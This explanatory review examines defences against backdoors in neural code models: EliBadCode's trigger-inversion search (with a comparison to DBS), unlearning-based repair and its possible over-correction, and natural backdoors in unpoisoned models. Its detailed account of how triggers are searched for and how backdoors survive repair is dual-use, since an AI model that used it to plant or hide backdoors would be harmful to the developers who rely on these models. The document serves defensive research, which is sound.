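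DBS fills each place in the trigger with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary (30,522 tokens for the language model BERT). The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works. However, the best mixture may be a blend that matches no real token. DBS controls this with a temperature λ:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{w_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{w_k/\lambda}}$$

Here αⱼ is token *j*'s share of the mixture, and *w*ⱼ is the score that the search adjusts. Many tokens have similar shares at a high temperature, but as the temperature falls, a single token comes to make up nearly all of the mixture. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the loss jumps between tokens and the search gets stuck.

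DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is low enough. If the loss is too high, it raises the temperature again, adds random noise to the scores and continues from there. A high loss means the search has settled on the wrong token, because the real trigger has a very low loss at any temperature.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,500 text models, about half of them with backdoors. It distinguished poisoned from clean models with an accuracy of 90.5% to 97.5%, depending on the task and test set, and took 3 to 10 minutes per model. It classified each model by comparing the lowest loss with a threshold that the researchers had set using models known to be clean or poisoned.

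### How EliBadCode searches

Sun and colleagues use a different search method. They consider only triggers in identifiers, so they can shrink the vocabulary before the search begins.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, and many contain characters that can't appear in a name. After removing every token that breaks Java's rules for identifiers, Sun and colleagues were left with 15,838. They apply only the rules that the language enforces, not style conventions such as capitalisation, so an attacker can't escape the filter by choosing an ugly name. The saving multiplies with each token in the trigger:

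$$\left(\frac{50{,}265}{15{,}838}\right)^5 \approx 320$$

For a five-token trigger, the number of possible sequences falls from about 3 × 10²³ to 10²¹, which is still far too many to try one by one.

EliBadCode next decides where to insert the candidate trigger in each clean sample. It masks one identifier at a time and measures how much the loss for the correct label changes:

$$d_i = \big|\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s),\,y) - \ell(f_{\theta^*}(s_i^{\text{masked}}),\,y)\,\big|$$

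It then uses the position with the smallest *d*ᵢ, where the model is least sensitive to a change.

The search itself uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers had developed to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests:

1. Start with five random tokens from the filtered vocabulary. Five tokens are enough for more than 90% of identifiers.
2. Insert them into the clean samples and calculate the gradient of the loss. For each of the five places, the gradient gives an estimate of how the loss would change with a different token there. Note the 64 most promising tokens for each place.
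3. Make 64 new candidates, each by replacing one randomly chosen token with one of its promising alternatives.
4. Calculate the actual loss of every candidate and continue with the best one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 rounds.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. For each label, the search tests about 6,400 of the 10²¹ possible candidates, so its success depends heavily on how well the gradient guides it.

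The attacker's trigger may have fewer than five tokens, in which case some of the recovered tokens are padding. EliBadCode removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. For example, if the complete sequence gives the target label a probability of 99%, a token is kept only if removing it lowers this to about 85% or less. Sun and colleagues call this step trigger anchoring. They chose the threshold by studying backdoored models whose triggers they knew. Anchoring could fail if either of two tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, because removing one would then change very little and the method would discard both.

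In code search, the attacker's target is a word in the user's query, so EliBadCode searches for the trigger and the target word together. DBS can't do this, so Sun and colleagues have no DBS results for code search.

### Why insensitive positions help

Giving an identifier a strange name can sometimes make even an unpoisoned model produce the wrong output. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, lowers the inversion loss just as a trigger does, so the search may return it instead of the attacker's trigger.

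An adversarial perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity to a particular part of the code and usually stops working elsewhere, whereas a trigger works almost anywhere because the model has learned to react to the tokens themselves. If a sequence still forces the target label at a position where the model hardly responds to ordinary changes, it is therefore more likely to be a trigger.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with one defective function and a backdoored CodeBERT detector. They optimised an adversarial name for the function's first identifier, then moved it to the others. The real trigger made the detector label the function as non-defective at every position, but the adversarial name did so only at some, including the first, third and eighth. This only partly matched the model's sensitivity, which was highest at the first, second and eighth positions. The adversarial name failed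 at the second position and worked at the third, where the model was less sensitive.

The search itself provides better evidence. It found an effective trigger in 25 rounds when it used the least sensitive position in each sample. It took longer at more sensitive positions, and at some of them it found no effective trigger in 100 rounds.

### What each stage contributes

Sun and colleagues also removed the stages one at a time for a CodeBERT defect detector with a backdoor. The preprint, *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), has more details of this experiment than the final paper. The last two columns show the results after the researchers used the recovered trigger to repair the model:

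| Version | Rounds needed | Edit distance to true trigger | ASR after repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 25 | 6 | 0.24% | 62.57% |
| Without vocabulary filter | not found | 9 | 100% | 63.73% |
| Without choice of position | 52 | 6 | 0.24% | 62.57% |
| Without anchoring | 25 | 15 | 0.08% | 60.98% |

Without the vocabulary filter, the method failed completely. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space. Another likely reason is that operators, brackets and other symbols take up some of the 64 places on each list of promising tokens. Many of them could disturb the model's prediction by breaking the syntax, which would draw the search away from the trigger. Either way, the method depends heavily on the assumption that the trigger is part of a name.

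Choosing an insensitive position halved the number of rounds but didn't change the result. It may matter more when the search would otherwise run out of rounds. The experiment covered only a poisoned model, so it doesn't show whether the choice of position also prevents false alarms on clean models.

Without anchoring, the repair removed the backdoor slightly more thoroughly but reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell most, to 54.92%, on functions containing one of the padding tokens. The repair had evidently changed how the model reacted to these harmless tokens.

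### Clean samples and search time

Sun and colleagues used 30 clean samples per label. This gave the best results of the sizes they tried, but it was also the most their server could process, so it's unclear whether more would help. With fewer than 20, the search couldn't find the correct trigger, probably because many token sequences can flip the model's predictions on a handful of samples. Fifty rounds were too few for some CodeT5 models, but 100 were enough in all 27 combinations of attack, task and model.

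The researchers could recognise a failed search because they knew the trigger. If a real defender's search finds nothing, the model might be clean, or the search might have needed more samples or rounds.

The search took about 23 to 53 minutes on a server with two V100 graphics cards, depending on the task and model. DBS was considerably faster. Even 53 minutes is a modest delay, since the defender runs the search only once per model.

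The search takes much longer for models that write text or code. When Chen and colleagues ran EliBadCode's search on CodeBERT, it took about 15 minutes per label in defect detection but about 4 to 5.5 hours per target in code summarisation and code repair. A generative model also has no short list of possible outputs, so the defender would have to guess which ones an attacker might want. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) examines scanners that reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

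### How close the recovered trigger comes

Sun and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the known trigger using edit distance and BLEU. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. For BLEU, they used the known trigger as the reference.

| Task | EliBadCode: edit distance | EliBadCode: BLEU | DBS: edit distance | DBS: BLEU |
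|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 6 | 29.56 | 19 | 9.27 |
| Clone detection | 5 | 36.79 | 14 | 8.20 |

The true trigger has only ten characters, so an edit distance of 5 or 6 is large. The scores for clone detection suggest what happened. BLEU multiplies the score of a short string by

$$e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

where *r* is the length of the true string and *c* the length of the recovered one. If the search recovers five consecutive characters perfectly and misses the other five, this factor is *e*⁻¹, which gives a BLEU score of 36.79 and an edit distance of 5. These are exactly the reported values, so the search very probably found one half of the trigger and nothing of the other.

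An example in the preprint fits the defect-detection result equally well. The search returned five tokens, and anchoring kept two, which together spell the first half of the attacker's name except that one letter is capitalised. Replacing that letter and adding the five missing characters takes six edits.

Recovering half the trigger was enough because the backdoor responded to that half. Repairing the defect detector with it lowered the ASR of the complete trigger from 100% to 0.24%. The recovered trigger therefore works as an approximation, but a defender who wanted to search other repositories for the attacker's exact name would have only part of it.

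Edit distance is also a poor guide to whether the recovered trigger will be useful. The version without the vocabulary filter had a distance of 9 and failed completely, while the version without anchoring had a distance of 15 and succeeded. Padding tokens in the second version's recovered trigger increased the distance, but the trigger still contained the part that mattered.

A defender can also use the approximation to filter inputs, without repairing the model. For two of the attacks, Sun and colleagues removed input tokens whose vector representations closely matched those of the recovered trigger. They combined this with existing input checks, and the ASR fell to 0%. They don't report how often the combined filter removed tokens from clean code.

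Partial recovery may not be enough for every backdoor. In work on object detectors, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that attackers can train a model to respond only to one specific pattern, and that a search will miss the backdoor unless it recovers that exact pattern. Shen and colleagues found something similar in text, where DBS's detection accuracy was 87.5% when the trigger worked only with all its words present, compared with 95% and 100% for two other sophisticated attacks.

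A sequence that activates the backdoor may also have little to do with the attacker's trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search that found alternative triggers for the same backdoor in experiments on image models.

### The comparison with DBS

The preprint also reports results for repair using the triggers that DBS recovered. When the attacker had replaced function names with a fixed two-part name, the ASR stayed above 98% for all three models in both defect and clone detection. When the attack instead added a single short token to names, the ASR fell to between 33% and 61% in defect detection and between 50% and 88% in clone detection.

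The figures for defect detection make DBS look worse than it was. The lowest ASR after DBS, 32.59% for CodeBERT, is close to a clean detector's, so DBS probably removed most of that backdoor. DBS clearly failed in clone detection, where a clean model's ASR is near zero.

It's also unclear whether DBS performed as well as it could. Sun and colleagues gave it the same filtered vocabulary as EliBadCode, but say that a smaller vocabulary creates more dead ends for a search based on mixtures of tokens. They otherwise kept DBS's original settings, which its developers had chosen for text. They don't report DBS's results with the full vocabulary, so readers can't tell whether the filtering helped or hurt it overall.

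### Telling poisoned models from clean ones

After searching every label, EliBadCode applies an outlier test to the losses and classifies the model as poisoned if one label stands out. The test measures how far each label's value lies from the median. Sun and colleagues take it from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for image classifiers.

This can't work as described for defect or clone detection, because both have only two labels. The median of two losses is equally far from both, so Neural Cleanse's formula would give each a score of 0.67, however much they differ. That is well below its cut-off of 2, so the method would never flag the model. Sun and colleagues also assume that an attacker targets only a minority of labels, which is impossible when there are only two. They presumably used another rule for these tasks, such as DBS's fixed threshold, but they don't describe it.

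Comparing the two labels alone would be risky, because a clean model's predictions may also be much easier to change in one direction than the other. When Chen and colleagues ran the search on a clean CodeBERT detector, they found a name that changed 57% of the "defective" predictions to "not defective". The best name for the opposite direction changed only 18%. They later built a broader search, ScanNBT, to look for such weaknesses in clean models.

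Sun and colleagues tested detection on 24 models, 18 poisoned and 6 clean. EliBadCode raised no false alarms, while DBS wrongly flagged three of the six clean models. This is encouraging, but six models are very few. If EliBadCode wrongly flagged 39% of clean models in general, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these six, so the test is compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 39% at 95% confidence.

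The advantage over DBS is uncertain for the same reason. The two methods disagreed on only three clean models. Even if both were equally prone to false alarms, all three disagreements would favour the same method a quarter of the time.

Sun and colleagues write that EliBadCode can effectively tell the two kinds of model apart, but they don't say how many of the 18 poisoned models it caught. Even if it caught all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 15% at the same confidence level.

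### Triggers that the search cannot represent

All three attacks in EliBadCode's tests changed identifiers. Its vocabulary filter removes the spaces, operators and punctuation that a dead statement needs. Like CodeDetector, the search might still find an invented name inside such a statement, but not a statement made only of common tokens and symbols.

Triggers based on code structure, such as a particular kind of loop or indentation, are even harder to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues explain that gradient methods can't adjust these features smoothly while keeping the program valid, and suggest searching graphs of the program's structure instead. For text models, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a large language model to generate the triggers, and its tests include backdoors that respond to writing style or sentence structure.

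EliBadCode also needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. For a model available only through an online service, Sun and colleagues suggest training a copy on the service's answers and searching the copy for a trigger. But ordinary code almost never activates the backdoor, so a copy trained on answers to ordinary code may not inherit it. Finding no trigger in the copy would therefore be weak evidence that the original is clean.

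## Unlearning the trigger

After EliBadCode reconstructs a likely trigger from the model's weights, it uses that trigger in a short round of further training, called unlearning. This training is meant to stop the trigger from producing the attacker's target output.

### The repair step

Sun and colleagues assume the defender has clean, labelled samples amounting to 10% of the original training data. They insert the recovered trigger into 20% of these samples and fine-tune the backdoored model on the full set. The unchanged samples keep the model accurate on ordinary code. Accuracy fell when the researchers put the trigger into too many samples.

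The repair updates only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the code into a label. Updating every weight with so little data reduced accuracy. The repair took about one minute for a CodeT5 defect detector, eight minutes for a CodeT5 clone detector and 11 to 30 minutes for code search.

Unlearning needs far more data than the search for the trigger, which uses only 30 samples per label. For Devign, 10% of the training data is about 2,185 clean functions, and 20% of those, or about 437, would receive the trigger. The paper gives this number as about 218, which would be only 10% of the functions.

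### Two descriptions of the training

The paper describes the unlearning in two ways that don't agree. In the method section, the researchers give triggered samples the attacker's target label *y*\* and reverse the sign of the second half of the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(s),\,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,y^*)\sim X^*}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(s^*),\,y^*)$$

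The attacker wanted a low loss on triggered samples with the target label, and the defender now wants a high one. Raising a loss in this way is called gradient ascent. In the account of the experiments, however, the triggered samples carry their correct labels. Ordinary training on them amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(s),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(s \oplus t),\,y)$$

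where *t* is the recovered trigger. Either procedure makes sense alone, but the label and the sign have to match. Subtracting the loss for correct labels would train the model to get triggered code wrong.

For a defective function, both procedures push the detector towards "defective". For a sound function, relabelling trains the detector to keep classifying it as sound, so the trigger should stop carrying any information. Subtraction still pushes the detector towards "defective", because it only penalises the target label.

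Subtracting the loss also has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps rising as the target label's probability falls. For example, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss from 4.6 to 6.9.

If the account of the experiments is accurate, the published results depend on relabelling, although some of the defect-detection results are more consistent with subtraction.

### Results in 27 scenarios

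The tests combined three attacks, three tasks and three models, with 2% of the training data poisoned. CodePoisoner replaces a function's name with a fixed one, and BadCode adds a fixed token to a name. AFRAIDOOR uses the gradients of a model to choose misleading names, which vary from program to program. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair, or the average normalized rank (ANR) for code search:

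| Attack and task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defect detection (ASR) | 100% → 0.24% | 98.64% → 0.15% | 98.48% → 2.39% |
| BadCode, defect detection (ASR) | 99.52% → 1.95% | 99.92% → 3.27% | 99.84% → 2.71% |
| AFRAIDOOR, defect detection (ASR) | 96.05% → 9.71% | 95.31% → 10.55% | 96.43% → 10.58% |
| CodePoisoner, clone detection (ASR) | 100% → 5.86% | 100% → 3.16% | 100% → 5.17% |
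| BadCode, clone detection (ASR) | 100% → 8.13% | 100% → 5.19% | 100% → 5.00% |
| AFRAIDOOR, clone detection (ASR) | 94.76% → 15.11% | 93.12% → 16.20% | 95.28% → 14.08% |
| CodePoisoner, code search (ANR) | 10.04 → 25.12 | 9.50 → 24.76 | 9.11 → 24.98 |
| BadCode, code search (ANR) | 10.56 → 25.69 | 10.25 → 24.77 | 9.17 → 25.09 |
| AFRAIDOOR, code search (ANR) | 11.01 → 25.21 | 10.30 → 24.20 | 9.16 → 25.53 |

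The repair greatly weakened every backdoor. The lowest ASRs are in defect detection, but clone detection is the more informative test because a clean CodeBERT clone detector has an ASR of only 1% to 2%. Compared with that baseline, the repair left a little of the CodePoisoner and BadCode backdoors and considerably more of the AFRAIDOOR backdoor, probably because a single recovered sequence can't represent a trigger that changes with each program. Some of AFRAIDOOR's remaining ASR of 14% to 16% may not come from the backdoor, since names chosen to mislead a model can also fool a clean one. Sun and colleagues don't report how often AFRAIDOOR's names fool a clean model.

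In code search, the repair moved triggered snippets from about 10th to about 25th place in a list of 100. Before the attack they ranked around 50th, so the repair undid less than two-fifths of the attack's effect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the snippets did not return to their original rank, but argue that developers rarely look beyond the top ten results. Filtering the training data with KillBadCode did better, with an average ANR of about 55.

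This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the snippets as initially ranked "in the top 50%". If they were spread evenly over the top half of the list, their average rank would have been 25 and the repair would be complete. But elsewhere the researchers give the starting point as the 50% position, which fits the ANR of about 47 for clean models in the KillBadCode experiments.

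The repair lowered the accuracy of defect detectors by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The abstract gives the average loss for BadCode as 0.01%, but the loss calculated from the accuracies in the results is 1.19 points. The researchers may have written a fraction of about 0.01 as a percentage without converting it. The F1 scores of clone detectors rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the extra training.

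To test whether extra training alone would remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned the models poisoned by CodePoisoner and BadCode on the same amount of clean data without the trigger. The ASR stayed between 92% and 99% in defect and clone detection, so removing the backdoor in these two tasks requires the recovered trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for well over a third of the improvement in code search, where it raised the ANR to between 15 and 16.

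In the same control, clone detectors' ordinary performance improved just as much without the trigger, which supports the researchers' explanation. Defect detectors were about 1.2 points more accurate after ordinary fine-tuning than after unlearning, so unlearning seems to have caused their loss of accuracy.

A defender could also easily repair a model that was never poisoned, because a search can find names that strongly affect a clean model. Chen and colleagues call this kind of weakness a natural backdoor. When Sun and colleagues ran the full procedure on clean models, defect detectors lost 0.1 to 1 point of accuracy, so a false alarm does little harm.

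### Signs of over-correction

A repaired defect detector should respond to the trigger as a clean detector does. In the KillBadCode experiments, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 27.76% for BadCode's fixed token on a clean CodeBERT detector and 26.99% on a new model trained on the filtered data. EliBadCode's repair lowered the ASR for BadCode on CodeBERT to 1.95%, well below both values.

The contrast is even greater for CodePoisoner. The Devign test set has 1,255 defective functions, so an ASR of 0.24% means that the repaired CodeBERT detector labelled only three of them "not defective" when they contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary code was 62.57%, so it mislabelled about 1,020 of the 2,732 test functions. If it missed equally few defects without the trigger, nearly all of those mistakes would be sound functions labelled defective, or about 69% of the sound functions.

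More likely, the repair reversed the trigger's effect, so the trigger now makes a function look defective. The EliBadCode paper does not discuss this possibility. The evidence for it is indirect because the clean baseline comes from a different paper, with separately trained models and somewhat different triggers.

Subtracting the loss would produce this result. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, analyse an objective of the same form for text classifiers. If *z* is the raw score for each label and *p* its probability, the gradients of the loss for the target label are

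$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every other label } k$$

Gradient ascent follows these gradients upwards, so it lowers the target label's score and raises all the others, whether or not they are correct. Chapagain and colleagues call the result trigger shifting. A defect detector has only one other label, which gains all the probability that the target label loses.

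Their experiments also show how a low ASR can hide the problem. The researchers added a trigger, an unusual sentence structure, to film reviews and measured how often a language model still classified the reviews correctly. A model trained only on clean data was right 79% of the time. After an unlearning method that penalises the attacker's output, the model classified only 6% of the negative reviews as positive, the attacker's label, but its accuracy on triggered reviews was 67%. The researchers' own method trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. That model classified 20% of the negative reviews as positive, but its accuracy was 79%, the same as the clean model's. The 67% is an average of three runs that varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

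The equivalent test for EliBadCode would be to insert the trigger into defect-free functions and count how many the repaired detector labels defective. Over-correction would show up as false alarms. Sun and colleagues do not report this count.

Another, less interesting explanation is that Sun and colleagues may not have calculated ASR by the formula in their paper. They cite the CodeDetector paper for the measure, and its definition leaves out functions that the model had already misjudged, while their formula includes them. If they did leave those functions out, an ASR near zero would mean that the trigger changes almost no predictions, as it should after a good repair.

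### Gradient ascent on BERT and CodeBERT

In *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024) at the University of Houston tested gradient ascent directly on a code model. They compared the text model BERT, trained to classify film reviews, with a CodeBERT defect detector. The trigger was a fixed sentence for BERT and randomly generated dead code for CodeBERT. Their defender had the actual poisoned samples, whereas a defender using EliBadCode has only an approximate trigger.

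Gradient ascent can destroy useful knowledge along with the backdoor, so their method, LyA, adds a penalty for changing important weights:

$$\text{EWC} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here θ₀,ᵢ is a weight before unlearning, θᵢ is its current value and *F*ᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight. The full objective is

$$\lambda\,\big(\text{EWC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{EWC}_{\text{poison}}\big) - \ell_{\text{poison}}$$

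The first term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean samples, while the second encourages changes to weights that matter for poisoned ones. The setting λ determines how much these two terms count relative to the last term, which is the gradient ascent.

Kazemi and colleagues trained for 30 epochs. For CodeBERT they also recorded the results at an earlier point, when the model gave the attacker's label to about half of the poisoned samples, as if it were guessing. These are their results, with LyA at its largest λ for each model:

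| Method | BERT: accuracy | ASR | CodeBERT: accuracy | ASR | CodeBERT, stopped early: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on clean data | 88.67% | 11.03% | 62.04% | 4.58% | 61.75% | 2.69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.44% | 100% | 60.51% | 61.92% | 60.40% | 60.37% |
| Gradient ascent | 78.82% | 1.94% | 46.23% | 0% | 57.10% | 38.96% |
| LyA | 81.87% | 1.29% | 47.66% | 0.08% | 58.02% | 36.94% |

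LyA worked fairly well on BERT, though the model was several points less accurate than a retrained one. It failed on CodeBERT, where both LyA and gradient ascent removed the backdoor mainly by making the detector label almost every function defective. Their results were close to those of a detector that labels every function in Devign's test set defective, which has an attack success rate of 0% and an accuracy of 45.94%. Stopping early preserved more accuracy but also more than a third of the attack's success.

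Kazemi and colleagues suggest that code has stricter rules than English and that code datasets are less varied, which would make it harder for CodeBERT to recover. The objective may be another reason, because it contains no loss on clean samples. Nothing in it directly rewards correct classification of ordinary code, and the penalty only slows the damage. EliBadCode trains on clean samples at the same time and changes only the last layer, which may be why its detectors stayed above 61% accuracy.

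The retrained CodeBERT learned only from clean data, yet its ASR was 4.58%, far below the 21% to 46% for clean detectors in the KillBadCode experiments. Its accuracy was similar to theirs, so the Houston team probably counted only predictions that the trigger changed. Compared with 4.58%, EliBadCode's ASRs of 2% to 3% would not look unusually low, so they would be weaker evidence of over-correction.

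### Whether unlearning one trigger affects others

EliBadCode repairs a model using one recovered trigger, and its tests measure the model's response to one attacker's trigger. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to plant several backdoors in a model, because this would increase the risk of detection. Two studies from 2026, one on image models and one on language models, examined more directly what happens to other triggers.

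The image study, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested what happens when the defender knows the original trigger and fine-tunes backdoored models on correctly labelled images that contain it. For most kinds of trigger, this reduced the ASR to roughly the level of random guessing. However, patterns that looked different from the original often still produced the attacker's label, and a new search on the repaired model found more such patterns. BAN, a published repair method that doesn't use the trigger, had similar results. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the original trigger's ASR to between 8% and 21%, but the alternatives still worked 74% to 87% of the time.

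The researchers argue that the original trigger shifts an image's internal representation in a particular direction, which the last layer has learned to associate with the target label. Many other changes to the image can cause the same shift, and unlearning one of them may leave the association in place.

If code models work the same way, a repaired detector might still respond to untested names. EliBadCode changes only the last layer, so the trigger still produces the same internal representation in the layers below. This could also help the defender, because if the last layer stops reacting to that representation, any other name that produces it should lose its effect too.

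The image results don't carry over directly to code, though. The researchers used the model's gradients to tailor each alternative pattern to a single image, and allowed each pixel to change by up to an eighth of its range. Changes this large can often fool clean image models as well. Someone attacking a code model would need a valid name, preferably one that works in many programs.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), the study of language models, gives more reason for hope. It used six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write about something positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

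The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue the text normally after its trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or those that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without a trigger did not suppress it. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the two language backdoors during pretraining, removing either one disabled the other.

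Bouger and colleagues measured how removing each backdoor changed the activity inside the model. Removing one backdoor tended to disable a second if it changed this activity in much the same way as removing the second directly. In Llama 3.1, the average rank correlation between the difference between the two changes and the second backdoor's remaining ASR was 0.93.

The fixed sentences were the exception, as their ASR stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. This matters for code repair, where the attacker's target is often one fixed malicious program. Another limitation is that the triggers shared a form. As Bouger and colleagues point out, the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. By analogy, unlearning one strange identifier might protect a code model against others, but there is less reason to expect it to work against dead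 code or a change of coding style.

The two studies can both be right because the image study looked for new ways to activate the same backdoor, while the language study tested whether removing one backdoor disables another planted separately. Neither tested code models, so it remains unknown whether a code model repaired with one trigger is safe from others.

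## Trigger-like weaknesses in models that nobody poisoned

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of natural backdoors in code models. These backdoors are trigger-like weaknesses that a search can find even when nobody has attacked the model.

### What counts as a natural backdoor

The term comes from research on image and text models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets four conditions for a backdoor: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, some fixed change to an input makes the model give a particular wrong label, the change works on most inputs of the affected class, and a person would still classify the changed input correctly.

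These conditions don't depend on where the weakness came from. A natural backdoor arises from clean data and standard training. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 clean models and found 315 natural backdoors in them, with at least one in every model. In one text classifier, adding a single everyday noun changed the prediction for 90% of the test reviews.

A natural backdoor resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many inputs. Tao and colleagues point out, however, that such a perturbation must be too small for people to notice and has no specific target label. Chen and colleagues add that it need not resemble anything in the data, whereas a natural trigger consists of ordinary features that the model has wrongly learned to rely on.

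This second distinction is hard to apply because Chen and colleagues found their triggers with EliBadCode's search, which uses the same kind of optimisation that produces adversarial perturbations. To show that a trigger is natural in their sense, they have to trace it to the training data, which they did for only two of their four tasks.

### How common they are

Chen and colleagues tested six models. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on clean data for defect detection, code search, code summarisation (describing a function in English) and code repair. They used StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B as downloaded, and only for summarisation. They tested GPT-3.5 indirectly.

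Each task needs target outputs. Defect detection has two, one for each label. In code search, the aim was to raise a snippet's rank for queries containing "file" or "data". In summarisation, it was to turn a word into its opposite, such as "open" into "close", and in repair to do the same with `true` and `false` or with `==` and `!=`. This makes 12 targets for each of the three smaller models and four for each of the two larger ones, or 44 scenarios in total. These are the averages for each task:

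| Model | Defect detection (ASR) | Code search (ANR) | Summarisation (ASR) | Repair (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.65% | 27.23 | 5.80% | 5.85% |
| CodeT5 | 6.39% | 28.06 | 13.30% | 3.11% |
| UniXcoder | 68.06% | 26.52 | 3.64% | 2.29% |
| StarCoder-1B | n/a | n/a | 5.40% | n/a |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | n/a | n/a | 7.10% | n/a |

The attack success rate (ASR) here counts only predictions that the trigger changed. The most effective name for UniXcoder changed 73.82% of its "defective" predictions to "non-defective". Planted triggers are stronger, with an ASR near 100% in defect detection and an average normalized rank (ANR) of about 10 in code search.

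Chen and colleagues don't report how often a random five-token name changes the prediction, so it's unclear how much of the effect in defect detection requires a special name. A detector that is right about 60% of the time probably has many borderline cases in which any odd name could change the prediction.

The low rates for the two larger models don't show that size protects a model. The smaller models had similar rates in summarisation, and nobody tested the larger ones on defect detection, where the smaller ones did worst.

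Triggers also carried over between models, though usually with less effect. To test GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public, Chen and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model on its summaries of Java functions and searched that model for triggers. For one of the four targets, they found a trigger that worked on GPT-3.5, with an ASR of 12%. The triggers for two other targets worked only on the smaller model, and the search found none for the fourth.

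Some of these triggers are names that a programmer might choose by accident. In one code-search example, replacing a variable name with another common one moved a snippet containing a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place.

### Skewed associations in the training data

Chen and colleagues suspected that some tokens occur unusually often with one output and that the model learns this as a shortcut. To test this, they calculated for each token the share of its occurrences that came with the target output, *x*ₜ, and compared it with the shares for all other tokens:

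$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average share over the whole vocabulary and σ is the standard deviation. A token counts as biased if *z* is above 3. Each of CodeBERT's six triggers for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased token, and the highest *z* was 17.77.

They then removed one token at a time from each trigger. Removing the biased token weakened the trigger considerably, while the unbiased tokens usually made little difference. In one code-search example, removing the biased token raised the ANR from 30.99 to 40.86. If the snippets originally ranked around the middle of the list, that undid about half of the trigger's effect.

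The removal experiment is the stronger evidence, because the *z*-score only shows a correlation. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how many tokens in the vocabulary score above 3, which the paper does not report. But bias alone was not enough to make a token an effective trigger, since the five most biased tokens worked only slightly better than random ones in code search.

The biased tokens suggest a less alarming explanation. In all four summarisation triggers, the biased token is the target word. For example, the trigger that puts "read" in summaries contains "read". The code-search triggers likewise contain "data" or a common identifier for a filename. A model that sees "read" in a function's name and describes the function as reading something is using the name much as a programmer would, and it is wrong in these cases because the name is misleading.

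Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They say a feature with a legitimate connection to the answer, such as an unsafe copying function in defect detection, is not a natural backdoor merely because it is predictive. The risk arises when the model relies on it too much. But they don't specify how much reliance is too much, and they concede that the boundary is not always clear.

They did not apply either test to defect detection, where the triggers were strongest. The only CodeBERT trigger they print for this task is a name made of five words. One never occurs in Devign, and two others occur in fewer than ten functions each. A word absent from the data can't have a skewed association there, so this trigger may be closer to an adversarial perturbation, unless one of the two more common words causes most of its effect.

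Chen and colleagues also varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs. CodeBERT's ASR in defect detection stayed around 40%, which they take as evidence that the training procedure matters little. However, every version started from the same pretrained CodeBERT and used the same dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of the pretrained weights. Their results support skewed data as one cause in two tasks, but they conclude that it is the primary cause.

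### How the defences did

Chen and colleagues tested five defences against these triggers. These are the ASRs for defect detection:

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

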